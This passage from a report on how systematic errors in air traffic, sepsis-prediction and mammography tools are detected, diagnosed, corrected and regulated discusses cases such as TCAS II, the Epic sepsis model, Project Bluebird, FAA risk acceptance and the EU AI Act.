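| 2000 | They draft a first correction |
| January 2001 to February 2002 | The fault occurs in Japan, Belgium, France and Germany |
| July 2002 | The Überlingen collision |
| 2003 | Analysts identify the wording fault; work begins on a better correction for reversals |
| July 2004 | A mature draft of that correction is ready |
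| June and September 2008 | US and European standards bodies approve version 7.1 |
| December 2011 | The European Union makes version 7.1 mandatory |
| March 2012 | The requirement takes effect for new aircraft |
| 1 December 2015 | Deadline for older aircraft |

Analysts had described the reversal fault in TCAS and drafted a correction about two years before the fault contributed to the collision at Überlingen, so the accident investigation did not discover it. According to *SIR Final Report* (Chabert, 2004), a study for EUROCONTROL, TCAS worked as specified that night, but its reversal logic did not do what its designers intended. Either the first correction or the later one could have made a reversal possible. Almost 16 years passed between the analysts' prediction and the European deadline for correcting older aircraft.

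The work on the accident helped reveal that the fault can also occur when only one aircraft has a working TCAS, a variant that the 2000 correction did not cover. Chabert notes that someone had already identified such a scenario in 1995, in the previous version of the software.

Pilots could hardly have found the reversal fault through their own experience. EUROCONTROL found two cases in which both aircraft had TCAS, in 2009 data covering 3.4 million flight hours over the UK and France. Each case involves two aircraft, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would meet one roughly once in a thousand years. The crew would then know they had nearly collided, but not that the software should have changed its advice.

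Analysts could find the fault through monitoring because they knew what to look for. Between 2001 and 2005, they found eight cases in European airspace besides Überlingen, and in each of them only chance prevented a collision. EUROCONTROL adds that these cases were found only when people actively searched for them. The wording fault was much more common. According to SKYbrary's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2022), analysts found many instances of it in recorded and reported events, so pilots' reports may have helped them find it.

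Such rare events make the danger hard to estimate. EUROCONTROL multiplied the frequency of each fault by the chance that it would end in a collision. Using data from 2002 and 2005, it estimated that the two faults together would cause one collision in Europe every 3 years. Adding the 2009 data changed the estimate to one every 7.5 years. The 2009 figures include only two events of each kind, and a count of two is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 0.25 to 7. Even the lower risk estimate was about ten times the tolerable rate of one catastrophic equipment failure per billion flight hours.

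Part of the delay came from the correction itself. The 2000 draft would have worked in only half of the cases, because only one of the two TCAS units, selected by the aircraft's electronic address, was allowed to start a reversal. The draft also had some negative effects in a scenario based on US traffic. After engineers solved both problems, standards bodies on two continents had to agree on the new version.

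In comments published by EASA, the European aviation safety agency, Boeing objected to the new wording, "Level off, level off", because it could cause excessive manoeuvres and further unnecessary advisories. Boeing called the improved reversals an incremental benefit and supported adding them if airlines thought this necessary and cost-effective. But the European Commission accepted an "urgent need" to upgrade the whole fleet, according to FlightGlobal. Airlines still had until December 2015 to refit older aircraft, according to *TCAS version 7.1* (2012), a briefing from IFALPA, the international pilots' federation.

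### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many US hospitals, offers a model that uses those records to warn of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it at the University of Michigan. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, they compared its scores with what happened to patients in 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, counting a score of 6 or higher as an alert.

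| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33 per cent. It flagged 18 per cent of all stays, but only 12 per cent of the flagged stays involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with the condition.

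Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so even correct alerts were often of little use. The model could have sped up treatment for at most those 183, or about one in every 38 patients it flagged, with or without sepsis.

Researchers often summarise the performance of such a model by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. The Epic model had an AUC of 0.63.

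A doctor who receives such alerts can tell that many are false, but has little reason to look for patients the tool missed. The hospital holds every patient's records, so it could count these misses, but somebody has to decide to do it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* notes that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients.

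Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. The disagreement was at least partly about the reference outcome. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers conceded that Epic "isn't wrong" in its own analysis, but said it had identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

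Accounting for when alerts occur can considerably change the result of an evaluation. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, and the model's score reaches the alert level at two o'clock. An analyst will count this as a success if the only test is whether a patient with sepsis ever got an alert, but as a miss if the alert had to come before the sepsis was recognised. The stricter test is the relevant one for a hospital that wants earlier treatment.

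The Michigan figures do not apply everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version with AUCs ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several health conditions. A hospital with few such patients could therefore correctly report that the tool worked well, even if another hospital found it almost useless.

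Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as using fixed weights for each piece of patient information, and version 2 as a more flexible model that trains on local data and uses an international clinical definition of sepsis. These changes address the main criticisms, but the timing does not prove that the Michigan study caused them, since several other groups had also reported poor results.

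The new version is better at ranking patients by risk. In the *Multicenter Prospective Validation* study, which covered 227,091 hospital stays at four US health systems, its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92. But it still produced many alerts, most of them false. Even a fairly good model can produce mostly false alerts when the condition is uncommon, as in the earlier conflict probe example.

Local training also affects who can find the next error. When the weights were fixed, a fault that researchers found in Michigan was a good reason to look for the same fault elsewhere. If each hospital has its own version of the model, a fault may exist at only one hospital, which outside researchers may never study. Researchers who tested version 2 found large differences between institutions and advised each one to validate the model locally.

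### A scanner upgrade in Scotland

In breast screening, radiologists look at each woman's mammogram and recall her for further tests if they see something suspicious. An AI tool can score each mammogram and recommend recall if the score is above a threshold. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) tested a commercially available tool on past mammograms from a Scottish screening service, so its output did not affect the women's care.

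*Impact of different mammography systems on artificial intelligence performance* (2023) reports that the screening service recalled 2,774 of 55,916 women, or 5.0 per cent. The AI tool would have recalled far more, and its recall rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography equipment. Nobody had changed the AI tool, and there is no reason to think the women's health had suddenly worsened. The upgrade presumably altered the images so that the tool scored them higher.

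A modest change in the scores can greatly change how many women the tool recalls. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and the tool recalls the top 13 per cent. If an equipment software upgrade raises every score by 0.85 standard deviations, the tool will recall 39 per cent, even though it still ranks the women in the same order of suspicion. Raising the threshold can correct this, but a single threshold will then be too high for clinics that still have the old software.

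De Vries and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each software version, which they report reduced the recall rate from 47.7 to 13.0 per cent. With these thresholds, the tool would have flagged 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening (91.4 per cent) and 47 of 138 interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds. Flagging those 47 is a possible benefit, since routine screening had not found them. But a radiologist might not have agreed with the flags, and 13.0 per cent was still more than twice the service's own recall rate.

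If the tool had been in live use, radiologists would have found the fault quickly by counting recalls, without needing to know which women had cancer. At a clinic that screens 50 women a day, a recall rate of 13 per cent means six or seven recalls a day. A rate of 39 per cent means about 20, which radiologists would notice within a day or two.

An upgrade that lowered the scores would be more dangerous. If the recall rate fell from 13 to 4 per cent, the same clinic would have about two recalls a day. Staff might welcome this as fewer false alarms, while the tool was also missing more cancers. They would learn of those cancers only when women developed symptoms or came back for their next screening, normally three years later in the UK.

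The engineer who upgrades a mammography machine may not know that an AI tool depends on its images, and the tool's supplier may not hear about the upgrade. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* suggests that this could matter well beyond Scotland. It covered 498 machines, the majority of the machines in the UK screening programme, and found that image-processing versions and settings varied between sites and that software versions changed over time. The audit did not measure how any AI tool performed with these settings, so it does not show how much harm the differences do.

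### Faults found in trial runs

In two other British evaluations, researchers found faults while they were still testing a tool. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services. The system found more cancers than the first human reader, with a sensitivity of 54.1 per cent against 43.7, and was only slightly worse at clearing healthy women. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites on 9,266 current cases, without letting its output influence care. The new data differed enough from the earlier mammograms that the system's threshold needed adjusting.

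At NHS Grampian in Aberdeen, the images of 4,992 women never reached the AI tool. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* traces this to an old coding error that ended a session on the mammography system after 30 minutes of inactivity. The affected women were 29.1 per cent of those eligible for the study between February and October 2023. Human readers found cancer in 10.2 per 1,000 of the affected women and 10.3 per 1,000 of the others, so the missing images probably did not bias the study much.

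The fault may still have led to missed cancers. Among the 10,889 women in the evaluation, the AI tool helped to find 11 additional cancers, or about 1 per 1,000. At that rate, it might have helped to find 4 or 5 more among the women whose images it never received, although 11 cancers are too few for a reliable estimate. A person checking the tool's answers could not have found the fault, because the tool gave none for these women. But anyone who compared the number of women screened with the number of images the tool had received would have seen the gap. The same kind of comparison could reveal that a conflict probe had stopped receiving data on some flights.

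### The cases compared

Published cases overrepresent errors found by investigators and researchers. Accident investigators normally publish what they find, and researchers are rewarded for doing so. An engineer who notices a wrong setting and corrects it has little reason to tell the public. If organisations found 90 systematic errors themselves and published 2, while outsiders found 10 and published 8, outsiders would account for 80 per cent of the published cases but only 10 per cent of the errors found.

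Errors with severe consequences are also more likely to be published. Without the crash at Guam, the suppressed warning might have appeared only in an inspection report. Errors that nobody has found are missing from the public record.

The cases are therefore poor evidence of how often operators find errors, but better evidence of what can happen after someone finds one. People inside the responsible organisations knew about the faults at Guam and in TCAS II years before correcting them, and fatal accidents happened in between.

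| | Guam warning (conventional software) | TCAS II version 7.0 (conventional software) | Epic sepsis model, version 1 | Mammography AI in Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was wrong | Settings suppressed alerts over 96% of the area | Missing reversals; a spoken advisory that pilots misunderstood | Missed 67% of sepsis cases; about 7 in 8 alerts were false | Recall rate tripled after an equipment upgrade |
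| How long it lasted | February 1995 to August 1997 | From 2000; European deadline for correction December 2015 | At least from December 2018 to November 2022 | No effect on care, because the test used past images |
| Who could have seen it | Guam staff, regional office, FAA inspectors | Analysts with many flights' data; hardly any single crew | Hospitals and the developer | Anyone counting recalls by software version |
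| Who did | FAA inspectors in 1995; accident investigators in 1997 | EUROCONTROL's analysts | University researchers | Researchers evaluating the tool |
| From what data | Facility inspection; simulation of the flight | Simulations; later, recorded and reported events | Scores and outcomes for 38,455 hospital stays | Past mammograms, service recalls and cancer diagnoses |
| What changed | FAA restored the warning and planned central control of settings | Version 7.1, with new reversal logic and wording | Version 2, trained on local data | A separate threshold for each equipment software version |

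## Diagnosing, correcting and re-releasing the tool

Once somebody confirms that a tool repeats an error, the people responsible have to limit the harm, find the cause, change the tool, test the change, release it and watch the results. A hasty correction can cause new problems. For example, the first draft of a correction to TCAS II had negative effects in US traffic that engineers had to remove before release.

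### Limiting the harm

The easiest measure is to warn operators. A notice that eastbound aircraft may be 10 miles behind their predicted positions takes minutes to write, and the tool can stay in use. But the notice helps only the controllers who read it and remember it when they are busy. It also does little about missed conflicts, because controllers can't recheck every pair of aircraft that doesn't trigger an alert.

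A restriction is more dependable. The centre could switch off predictions for eastbound flights on the affected route and keep the rest. The FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026) treats this as a form of risk avoidance and gives an example in which three flight paths pass over one runway. If simultaneous operations are safe enough for two of the paths but not for the third, managers can forbid them only for the third. A restriction fails if someone has misjudged what triggers the error. If the real trigger is a strong west wind on any route, eastbound flights elsewhere are still exposed to the error.

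Returning to an earlier version makes sense if the errors began with an update. It won't help if the wind forecast is wrong, because the old version will use the same forecast. It also brings back any faults that the update corrected.

Withdrawing the tool entirely removes its benefits along with the error. In the earlier invented example, controllers found 80 per cent of conflicts by hand. With an aid, they found 95 per cent of the conflicts it flagged and 40 per cent of those it missed. If a fault cut the share it flagged from 90 to 80 per cent, controllers would still find 84 per cent of all conflicts (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40), more than they found without it. If years of relying on the aid had lowered their unaided rate to 70 per cent, switching it off would help only if it missed more than 45 per cent of conflicts.

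Gaube and colleagues call it "handover" when people take over from an AI system that fails, and point out that those people need enough awareness of the situation to do so safely. Controllers have a much better chance of taking over safely if a supervisor withdraws the tool in a quiet hour, with extra staff on duty, than during a storm.

The manual's severity ratings are another reason for caution about switching off an alert because of its false alarms. The FAA rates the loss of alerts as "major", because a pilot may have to take evasive action to avoid a collision, but rates false alarms as having minimal or no safety impact. By that standard, switching off the alert replaces a small hazard with a larger one. The rating for false alarms may be too low where nearly every alert is false, as in the West African system, and the FAA allows different ratings in particular cases.

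If the FAA confirms that an existing hazard is high-risk, its *Air Traffic Organization Safety Management System* (2018) requires the chief operating officer for air traffic either to approve interim measures that bring the risk down to an acceptable level or to stop the operation that causes it. Interim measures also need an end date and someone responsible for ending them. At Guam, the supposedly temporary suppression of the low-altitude warning lasted two and a half years.

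### Finding the cause by replay

In a replay, an analyst feeds the logged inputs back into the tool and checks that it makes the same wrong predictions. She then changes only one factor and sees whether the error disappears.

At least three different faults could put eastbound aircraft 10 miles behind their predictions:

- The weather supplier's forecast gives a west wind of 50 knots when the real wind is 20 (a data fault).
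- The forecast is right, but the latest version of the software reads the wind for a higher altitude, where it blows at 50 knots (a model fault).
- One centre has set the software to keep using each forecast for 12 hours, and the wind has dropped since the last one (a local setting fault).

The table shows the average error, in miles, that each replay would produce.

| Factor changed in the replay | Data fault | Model fault | Local setting fault |
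|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Winds measured at every altitude during the flights | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Previous software version | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Another centre's settings | 10 | 10 | 0 |

An analyst who tried only the measured winds could not tell whether the forecast or the setting was at fault. She might then complain to the weather supplier, who would find nothing wrong.

The weather supplier has to correct a data fault, and the correction helps every centre that uses the forecast. The developer has to correct a model fault and issue new software. Technical staff at the centre can correct a wrong setting, but somebody should check whether other centres have made the same choice. Retraining the model would be the wrong repair for a bad forecast, because the model might learn to subtract 30 knots from every westerly wind, and its predictions would be wrong again once the supplier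 corrected the forecast.

Changing one factor at a time can mislead an analyst when two faults partly cancel. Suppose the forecast wind is 30 knots too strong, which puts predictions 10 miles too far ahead after 20 minutes. The model also assumes that these aircraft fly 12 knots slower than they do, which moves the predictions back by 4 miles. The logged error is therefore 6 miles. If she corrects only the assumed speed, the error grows to 10 miles, and she may conclude that the old speed was right. Only correcting both faults brings the error to zero, so she should also test combinations of the likely causes.

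Replaying a recommendation is harder than replaying a prediction. If the controller turned an aircraft right and the corrected tool would have recommended a left turn, the recording doesn't show what would have happened after a left turn, so the analyst needs a simulator to model the new path.

### A repair that damages another flow

Sometimes the fault is in a trained model, and retraining is the right repair. But the same parameters affect many kinds of flight, so a change that improves the tool's performance on one traffic flow can worsen it on another.

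Suppose the developer retrains a model with extra weight on the eastbound arrivals it got wrong. One type of jet flies most of them, so the model learns that this type is slow. It then predicts late arrivals for jets of this type coming from the north, which are on time.

| Flow | Recommendations a month | Wrong before retraining | Wrong after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastbound arrivals | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 30 (3%) |
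| Same type of jet from the north | 500 | 10 (2%) | 70 (14%) |
| All other traffic | 8,500 | 170 (2%) | 170 (2%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 380 (3.8%) | 270 (2.7%) |

In this invented case, the overall error rate falls by more than a quarter, so the new model would pass a test of average accuracy. But the controllers who work the northern arrivals would, without warning, get seven times as many wrong recommendations as before.

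Local data can make a tool's predictions more accurate. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, used recorded flights over the UK to adjust a standard aircraft model. They tested the adjusted model on Boeing 737-800s descending during one week in July 2019. Its average error was 27 per cent lower than the standard model's for airspeed and 44 per cent lower for rate of descent. Some of the variation the adjusted model captures comes from local procedures and airlines' habits, so the same adjustment could make predictions worse in another country.

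The developer therefore has to rerun past cases from every site and compare the old and new versions flow by flow. These should include the cases that led to earlier corrections, in case the new version brings back an old fault. They should exclude the cases used for retraining, because the model will perform better on those than on new cases. With so many comparisons, some flows will look worse by chance, so a bad result is a reason to examine more cases from that flow before rejecting the new version.

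### Testing before live use

In shadow operation, the new version runs on live data but operators don't see its output. British researchers used this method to run Google's mammography system at 12 sites without influencing care. Shadow operation can reveal a broken data link or a kind of input that the recorded cases didn't contain.

A shadow test is less informative about recommended actions. Once the controller and the tool disagree, the traffic follows the controller's plan, and nobody learns whether the tool's plan would have caused trouble ten minutes later. The test also can't show whether controllers would notice the tool's mistakes, because the mistakes are never shown to them.

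A simulation with controllers can address both problems, because the aircraft can follow the tool's advice and researchers can plant errors to see who catches them. But the people who design the simulated traffic are unlikely to include a condition that nobody has thought of. A sensible sequence is to rerun past cases first, then use simulation, and finally run the tool in shadow for long enough to include the weather in which the original error appeared.

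### Project Bluebird

Project Bluebird is a British partnership between the air traffic provider NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. It develops AI agents that choose instructions for aircraft and tests them in a digital replica of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre manages. The idea is that an agent could eventually propose instructions for a controller to assess.

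Pepper and colleagues built the replica from records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, with a live data feed. A user chooses one or more sectors where an agent or a person controls simulated aircraft, while aircraft elsewhere repeat their recorded flights. The simulated aircraft vary in speed, climb rate and response time, as real ones do.

The replica also keeps two versions of the wind: a forecast that agents receive, and a "true" wind, hidden from them, that moves the aircraft. Either can come from records or be artificial, so a tester could forecast 50 knots, set the true wind to 20 and see what an agent does. The researchers built the replica to train and test agents, but an analyst also needs this separation to diagnose the wind fault by replay.

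In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), instructors assessed two agents against part of the basic course for trainee controllers at NATS. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for efficient routes that satisfy safety requirements. Each agent controlled traffic in three half-hour exercises that its developers had not been able to practise on. Instructors wrote reports on safety, controlling technique, planning and coordination with other sectors, and a separate assessor gave the final grades.

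In January 2025, Hawk was unsatisfactory in all four areas, and Falcon in all but coordination. CANSO, the trade body for air navigation providers, published the project's own account of its first trials. The team traced one agent's failure to a lack of processing power and decided to make the code faster instead of redesigning the agent. The diagnosis mattered because a new method would not have fixed slow code.

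The assessors commented that some aircraft had left the sector at the wrong level and that Hawk's plans seemed short-sighted. In response, the developers changed its rules so that it would identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. In August 2025, every aircraft reached its agreed level, and Hawk was satisfactory in everything except safety.

Neither agent let aircraft come too close, but the instructors who assessed them counted one unsafe instruction by Hawk and six failures to "ensure" separation. Trainees learn to ensure separation by giving instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if a pilot responds slowly, the weather changes or no further instruction follows. Software that counted only losses of separation would have missed this repeated weakness.

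The instructors' scores were reasonably consistent. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs by trainees or agents, and their agreement on Kendall's W was 0.64, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is complete agreement. They agreed about as closely when scoring agents as when scoring trainees.

The test covers much less than a controller's job. It uses a fictional sector and fixed agreements with neighbouring sectors, leaves out radio phraseology, and allows testers to switch off the wind for agents that can't handle it. It also has only three exercises. The developers had read the assessors' comments before revising Hawk, so if the August test used the same exercises, some of Hawk's improvement may be specific to those exercises. In tests on real traffic, aircraft outside the chosen sectors repeat their recorded flights and can't react to what an agent does, so the replica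 is less suited to finding damage like that caused by the detour through sector A's neighbour in the earlier example.

The newest findings are preliminary. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, had controllers comment aloud while watching two agents, Hawk and Falcon. The display marked the aircraft that the agent was taking into account and showed Falcon's planned routes. From this, the controllers could diagnose some mistakes, such as Hawk guarding against one aircraft catching up with another when their speeds differed by only 12 knots. They found Falcon's plans harder to interpret, and often judged that both agents fell short of good controlling.

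One controller described becoming more negative as an agent again failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft, remarking that "it's also doing it this time". This suggests that controllers can notice a repeated error when the instances come close together and the display shows what the software is considering. Procter and colleagues don't report how many controllers took part or what share of the agents' errors they caught.

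The project also plans to run agents in shadow, giving them live traffic data and comparing their decisions with those of controllers, according to Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers*. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) calls this potentially the world's first live shadow trial of a sector. Aerospace America reports that preparatory trials used historic traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet above London, and that live trials are planned for 2026. The grades and controllers' comments above all come from simulated exercises. Pepper and colleagues write that using agents in live operations would require substantial further validation and regulatory work, and that regulators have published principles for machine learning in air traffic management but no detailed standards.

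### How the FAA approves a change

Someone has to decide whether the test results are good enough for live use. Under the July 2026 edition of its manual, the FAA has a panel identify the hazards of a change and estimate the "predicted residual risk", the risk expected to remain once every safeguard is in place. If that risk is high, the change cannot go ahead.

For each hazard, the panel normally sets a safety performance target, a measurable goal used to check whether the prediction was right. The FAA tells panels to base the target on events less severe than the worst outcome, which is sensible because years could pass without a collision even if the tool were dangerous. In the wind example, a panel might require the average error of 20-minute predictions to stay below 2 miles in each direction of flight. If nobody collects the necessary data, collecting it should become one of the safeguards.

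The monitoring plan sets out who will check what, how often and for how long, and how they will detect harm to adjoining systems. A few weeks may be enough to see whether staff have got used to a procedure, but the FAA mentions several years for new separation criteria. A period like the 90 days planned for SMART would cover only one season's weather, so it could miss an error that appears only in winter storms or only in summer ones.

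A manager known as the risk acceptor must sign to accept the remaining risk before the change goes live. How senior this manager must be depends on the risk and on whether the change is local or national, but the responsibility lies with the organisations affected. An outside company can't accept risk on behalf of the air traffic organisation, so a developer could not approve its own correction. The risk acceptor is also accountable for ensuring that staff collect and analyse the monitoring data.

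If monitoring shows that the risk is higher than predicted, the risk acceptor can reconvene the panel to consider more safeguards, or accept the current risk as the new prediction. Either choice requires a revised document and new signatures. Accepting the current risk is reasonable if the first estimate was too optimistic and the actual risk is still tolerable. But it also lets a manager respond to a missed target by changing it, so the reasons in the revised document deserve close reading.

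A change that affects many facilities is normally national, and the FAA can accept its risk nationally. A facility needs its own assessment and local risk acceptance before it starts using the change if it can't meet all the national safeguards, or if it has hazards or causes that the national document doesn't cover. For example, a centre that waives the entry of interim altitudes might find that a corrected conflict probe still gives misleading alerts. This provision makes use of local knowledge, but only if somebody at the facility compares the national document with local practice.

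### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

This could work for the Scottish mammography fault. A supplier could propose to reset the tool's recall threshold after any upgrade to the imaging equipment, provided the tool still flagged an agreed share of known cancers. Clinics would then get the correction sooner. But a plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw, so a fault with an unexpected cause may need a repair outside the plan.

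The FAA has a narrower arrangement for national engineering changes. It requires no further assessment if a modification leaves the approved system requirements unchanged and an earlier safety document has already identified its implications. If a developer retrains a model often, either arrangement works only as well as the tests agreed beforehand. The retrained model in the earlier table would pass tests that measured only average accuracy.

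### Back in service

Releasing the new version at only some centres first leaves the others for comparison. The first group should include a centre where the original error occurred, to test whether the repair works, and one where it did not, to check whether the repair causes new problems. Each centre also needs to know how to return to the old version and who can order that.

Operators have to unlearn what they knew about the old version. A controller who used to add a minute to every eastbound prediction will be a minute out if they keep doing it after the fix. One UK controller, quoted by the technology magazine Stuff, recalled that colleagues were nervous when conflict alert arrived but soon gained confidence and learned the few situations in which it was wrong. An update can make that knowledge out of date without changing anything on the screen. A release notice should therefore describe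 the old error and ask staff to drop their workarounds, including the ones they never reported.

The analyst can start a new cumulative-sum chart for the eastbound flow on the day of the release, and another for any flow that looked worse in the reruns. She should wait for another strong west wind before closing the case.

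## Who is answerable for an undetected error

An analyst who replays the logs may find out why a tool was wrong, but that doesn't determine who should answer for the harm done before anyone checked the logs.

In the earlier example of a model fault, the latest version of the software uses wind data for the wrong altitude at every centre that runs it. The tool recommends a turn for an eastbound aircraft and predicts that it will pass 7 miles from another. The controller sees nothing odd and accepts the recommendation. The aircraft pass 3 miles apart, below the 5-mile minimum.

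### Four questions about one decision

"Who is responsible?" combines four questions: who decided, who could have known, who could have changed the tool, and who is legally liable. The table lists answers to the first three for this invented case.

| | What they decided | What they could have known | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | To accept the turn | That this turn was unsafe, if she had another source for the wind | This one instruction |
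| Shift supervisor | To leave the function on | That several controllers had doubts, if they told him | Whether his centre used the function that day |
| Air traffic provider | To adopt the new version | The pattern, if it pooled its records and sorted them by direction | Whether any of its centres used the version |
| Developer | To release the new version | The fault itself, by rerunning recorded flights | The software |
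| Regulator | To approve the change, or the provider's way of making changes | Whether anyone had tested the version flow by flow | The conditions of approval |

The controller made the decision closest to the event, and her voice is on the recording. But she had the least chance of knowing about the fault and no means of correcting it. If a pilot had just reported a west wind of 20 knots and her screen showed 50, she had reason to doubt the recommendation and shares the blame for ignoring the discrepancy. Without such a report, most of her colleagues would also have accepted the recommendation.

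What the provider "could have known" depends on what it chose to record, so a fairer test is what it had good reason to collect. Otherwise, a provider could avoid blame by keeping no logs and truthfully claiming that it had no evidence of a pattern.

The same error is also present at every centre. Suppose it produces 1,000 unsafe recommendations a year across the country and controllers stop 90 per cent of them. The other 100 get through, mostly to different controllers. If each centre investigates only its own cases, it will find a controller who accepted a bad turn and may send her for more training. Even if training raised every controller's catch rate to 95 per cent, 50 unsafe recommendations would still get through each year, whereas correcting the software would prevent all 1,000.

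The rules on legal liability differ between countries. In England, a patient harmed after a doctor follows wrong advice from an AI system might sue the hospital trust, either as the doctor's employer or for failing to provide a safe system of care, and might also sue the developer (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021, *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*). The trust or the developer may therefore have to pay damages for a decision the doctor made.

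### The duties in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The duties below apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 14, human oversight | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it |
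| 26, deployers | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it; monitor the system; keep its logs; tell the provider about risks |
| 72, monitoring after release | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, following a plan |
| 73, serious incidents | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities and investigate them |

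Article 14 would give the controller in the example a way to reject the turn and a warning about relying too much on the tool, but neither would reveal that the wind data was wrong. Article 72 is more useful against a systematic error because it makes somebody responsible for looking across many cases, although a monitoring plan that tracked only average accuracy could still miss the error on eastbound flights. Article 73 applies only after a serious incident, and a near miss that injures nobody might not count as one.

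In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council postponed many of these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to the final text from the Council of the European Union (2026), Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components in electricity supply. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The lawmakers said they postponed the duties because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready in time.

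Articles 72 and 73 have not been postponed, so they formally apply from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But they concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define a high-risk system have been postponed, so the two articles will probably have little effect before the later dates.

The EU also dropped its planned compulsory template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Developers can therefore fit the plan to the tool, but they can also decide whether to break down the results by wind, scanner or patient group.

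A developer that has lawfully sold or put into service even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start can also keep selling the same type without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Redesigning an exempt tool to remove a systematic error could therefore bring it under the full set of duties, which gives the developer a reason, though perhaps a small one, to send users a warning notice instead. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for use by public authorities.

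### Why aviation has separate rules

Few of these duties apply directly to air traffic control. The Act divides the product laws in Annex I into two sections. Manufacturers of medical devices and other products covered by Section A must generally meet the Act's own requirements. For products covered by Section B, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and each sector's own laws are supposed to impose the requirements on manufacturers.

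The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems reach civil aviation through Article 108, which amends the EU's main aviation regulation. When the European Commission adopts detailed aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take those requirements into account without interfering with aviation's existing authorities and certification procedures. The 2026 amendments added this instruction to seven more articles of the regulation because the original version had not covered all the relevant rule-making powers.

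A duty to take requirements into account is weaker than a duty to copy them. The instruction also covers only the part of the Act that contains Article 14, so it leaves out Articles 26, 72 and 73. Lawmakers moved machinery to Section B in the same set of amendments, but they required the new machinery rules to reflect Articles 72 and 73 as well. For an air traffic tool, any duty to search for repeated errors after release therefore has to come from aviation law. Aviation has long had its own rules on reporting incidents, so this is not necessarily a gap, but Article 108 doesn't guarantee that the aviation rules will match the Act on this point.

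Much also depends on what counts as a safety component. The amended Act's definition covers any component intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and any whose failure would endanger people or property. It excludes AI used solely for purposes such as service efficiency or performance optimisation, unless a failure would endanger health and safety. Conflict alert clearly qualifies. A flow tool that saves fuel and time is harder to classify. Its developer could call it an efficiency tool, but a controller who repeatedly receives too many aircraft because of it could reasonably disagree.

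### What EASA has proposed

EASA has to turn these general instructions into aviation rules. In *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the agency planned to write a general framework first and then adapt the rules for each part of aviation, including those for air traffic services, controllers' licences and ground equipment.

EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA expects to maintain the current level of safety. Public comments closed in March 2026. During an EASA conference in September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. At that point, air traffic providers had no finished set of AI rules to follow.

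In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels of AI:

- Level 0 collects and analyses information without a direct link to decisions.
- Level 1 assists a person, which is where most decision-support tools belong.
- Level 2 takes some decisions or actions automatically under human oversight.
- Level 3 works with little or no human intervention in real time.

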